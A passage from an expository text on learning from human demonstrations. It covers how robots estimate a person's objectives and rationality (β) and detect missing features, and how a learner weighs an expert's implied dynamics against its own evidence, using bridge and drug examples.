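Here φᵢ is the total of the feature along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that concern. βᵢ and θᵢ affect the probability only through their product, βᵢθᵢ. If the person neglects the laptop, βᵢ is close to zero and every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations about equally well.

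The robot looks for features the person may have neglected by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are controlling it. It compares this variation with simulations in which a program either pursues the feature or ignores it. A language model supplies prior probabilities for which features matter in the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered people's preferences significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or by passively collecting more data.

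Merker and colleagues estimate rewards, but a demonstrator's uneven attention can also distort estimates of dynamics. Suppose drug A always restores blood pressure but damages the kidneys of 80% of patients, while drug B restores blood pressure in 60% of patients and never damages the kidneys. If restoring blood pressure is worth 10 points and kidney damage loses 10, A is worth 2 points on average and B is worth 6. A clinician who watches only blood pressure will always give A.

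Suppose ITL has many records of A, none of B, and ε set to 2. It then requires A to be worth at least 2 points more than B, so B can be worth no more than zero. If the learner's model already treats B as safe for the kidneys, it must estimate that B never restores blood pressure. The clinician was right about blood pressure, but the learner treated each choice as a judgement about the kidneys as well.

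### How the learner's own evidence counts

The learner's own experience can outweigh even a strong presumption that the expert is competent. Suppose the expert's choices imply that the bridge fails 60% of the time, and the learner starts with 9 to 1 odds that the expert is right rather than that the bridge is safe. A safe crossing has a 40% chance if the expert is right and a 100% chance if the bridge is safe, so each one multiplies those odds by 0.4. After n safe crossings, the odds are 9 × 0.4ⁿ.

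| Safe crossings | Probability that the expert is right | Value of crossing to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 6.9 |

Three safe crossings reduce the probability that the expert is right from 90% to 37%. After six, it would fall below 50% even for a learner that started at odds of 99 to 1 in the expert's favor. The presumption of competence therefore hardly matters for an action with hundreds of recorded outcomes, but it is all the learner has for an untried one. The weight λ in the method of Wei and colleagues has a similar limit, since it can only strengthen the influence of recorded outcomes.

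The presumption can also stop the learner from collecting the evidence that would correct it. At odds of 9 to 1, crossing is worth only 2.6 points, so a learner planning a single trip takes the detour and learns nothing about the bridge. A learner that expects to make at least eight trips does better on average if it crosses until the bridge fails and then switches to the detour. It will probably lose a few points, but it has a 10% chance of gaining 4 points on every trip. This calculation assumes that a failure spoils only one trip, so it doesn't apply to a hospital testing an avoided treatment, where a failure could do much more harm.

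Warnings about rare dangers take much longer to overturn. If the expert's choices imply that the bridge fails 5% of the time, each safe crossing multiplies the odds that the expert is right by 0.95. A learner that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the expert's favor would need 43 safe crossings before it thought the expert more likely wrong than right. An expert's caution is especially valuable for rare failures, provided the expert has some way of knowing about them.

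### When the expert looks irrational under every hypothesis

The calculation above allows only two possibilities, a weak bridge or a safe one. If neither describes the real situation, Bayes' rule will still divide the probability between them. Bobu and colleagues developed a test for this problem. Their robot estimates both the person's objective θ and β, which measures how consistently the person pursues it. For each possible objective, it finds the β that best fits the observed behaviour. If that β is close to zero for every objective, the person looks irrational under all of them, and the robot infers that the true objective is missing from its list.

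Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of θ, because a larger θ could otherwise make up for a lower β.

In the bridge example, suppose the traveller crosses on dry days and takes the detour when it rains, which is on exactly half of trips. The learner has no record of the weather and considers only the three original hypotheses. If the bridge is safe, crossing is worth 4 points more than the detour. If the bridge is weak or the traveller dislikes it, crossing is worth 2 points less. Under all three hypotheses, the value of β that best fits an even split is 0, which would mean the traveller chooses at random.

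A low β is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't identify what. Rain might make the bridge weaker, which belongs in the dynamics, or make the traveller more nervous, which belongs in the reward. The traveller might also actually be choosing at random. Bobu and colleagues attribute a low β to the objective because they assume that the person and the robot act on the same system, but a learner can't do so when its own dynamics model might be wrong.

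A more flexible model can also hide the problem. If the learner can choose any failure probability, it can fit the even split perfectly by choosing 40%. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that a robot with a richer set of objectives would need much more varied input to discover that none of them fits.

In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's objectives covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the estimated β was low for every objective.

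The test failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body then also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong objective. This is the same kind of error as attributing the danger of heart failure to creatinine.

The opposite problem arose when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. According to the robot's formula, they should have lowered it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. Each demonstration therefore looked noisy on its own, although the robot found the right objective when it combined all 12. When many people independently depart from a model in the same way, a flawed model is a more likely explanation than incompetence.

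How a learner should respond to the warning depends on what it is trying to learn. In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot by pushing its arm while it worked. One version of the robot learned less from a push when the estimated β was low. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, this version ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than the other version (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the two versions did about equally well.

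Ignoring a push that it can't explain protects the robot from learning the wrong preference. A learner correcting its world model risks more by ignoring a choice it can't explain, because that choice may be its only sign of a danger missing from the model. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask the person it is working with what they meant. If the learner can't ask, it can look for something that predicts the choices, such as the weather. Once it finds that rain predicts them, it can offer the traveller a goal of a different value on wet days to find out whether rain weakens the bridge or just makes the traveller nervous.
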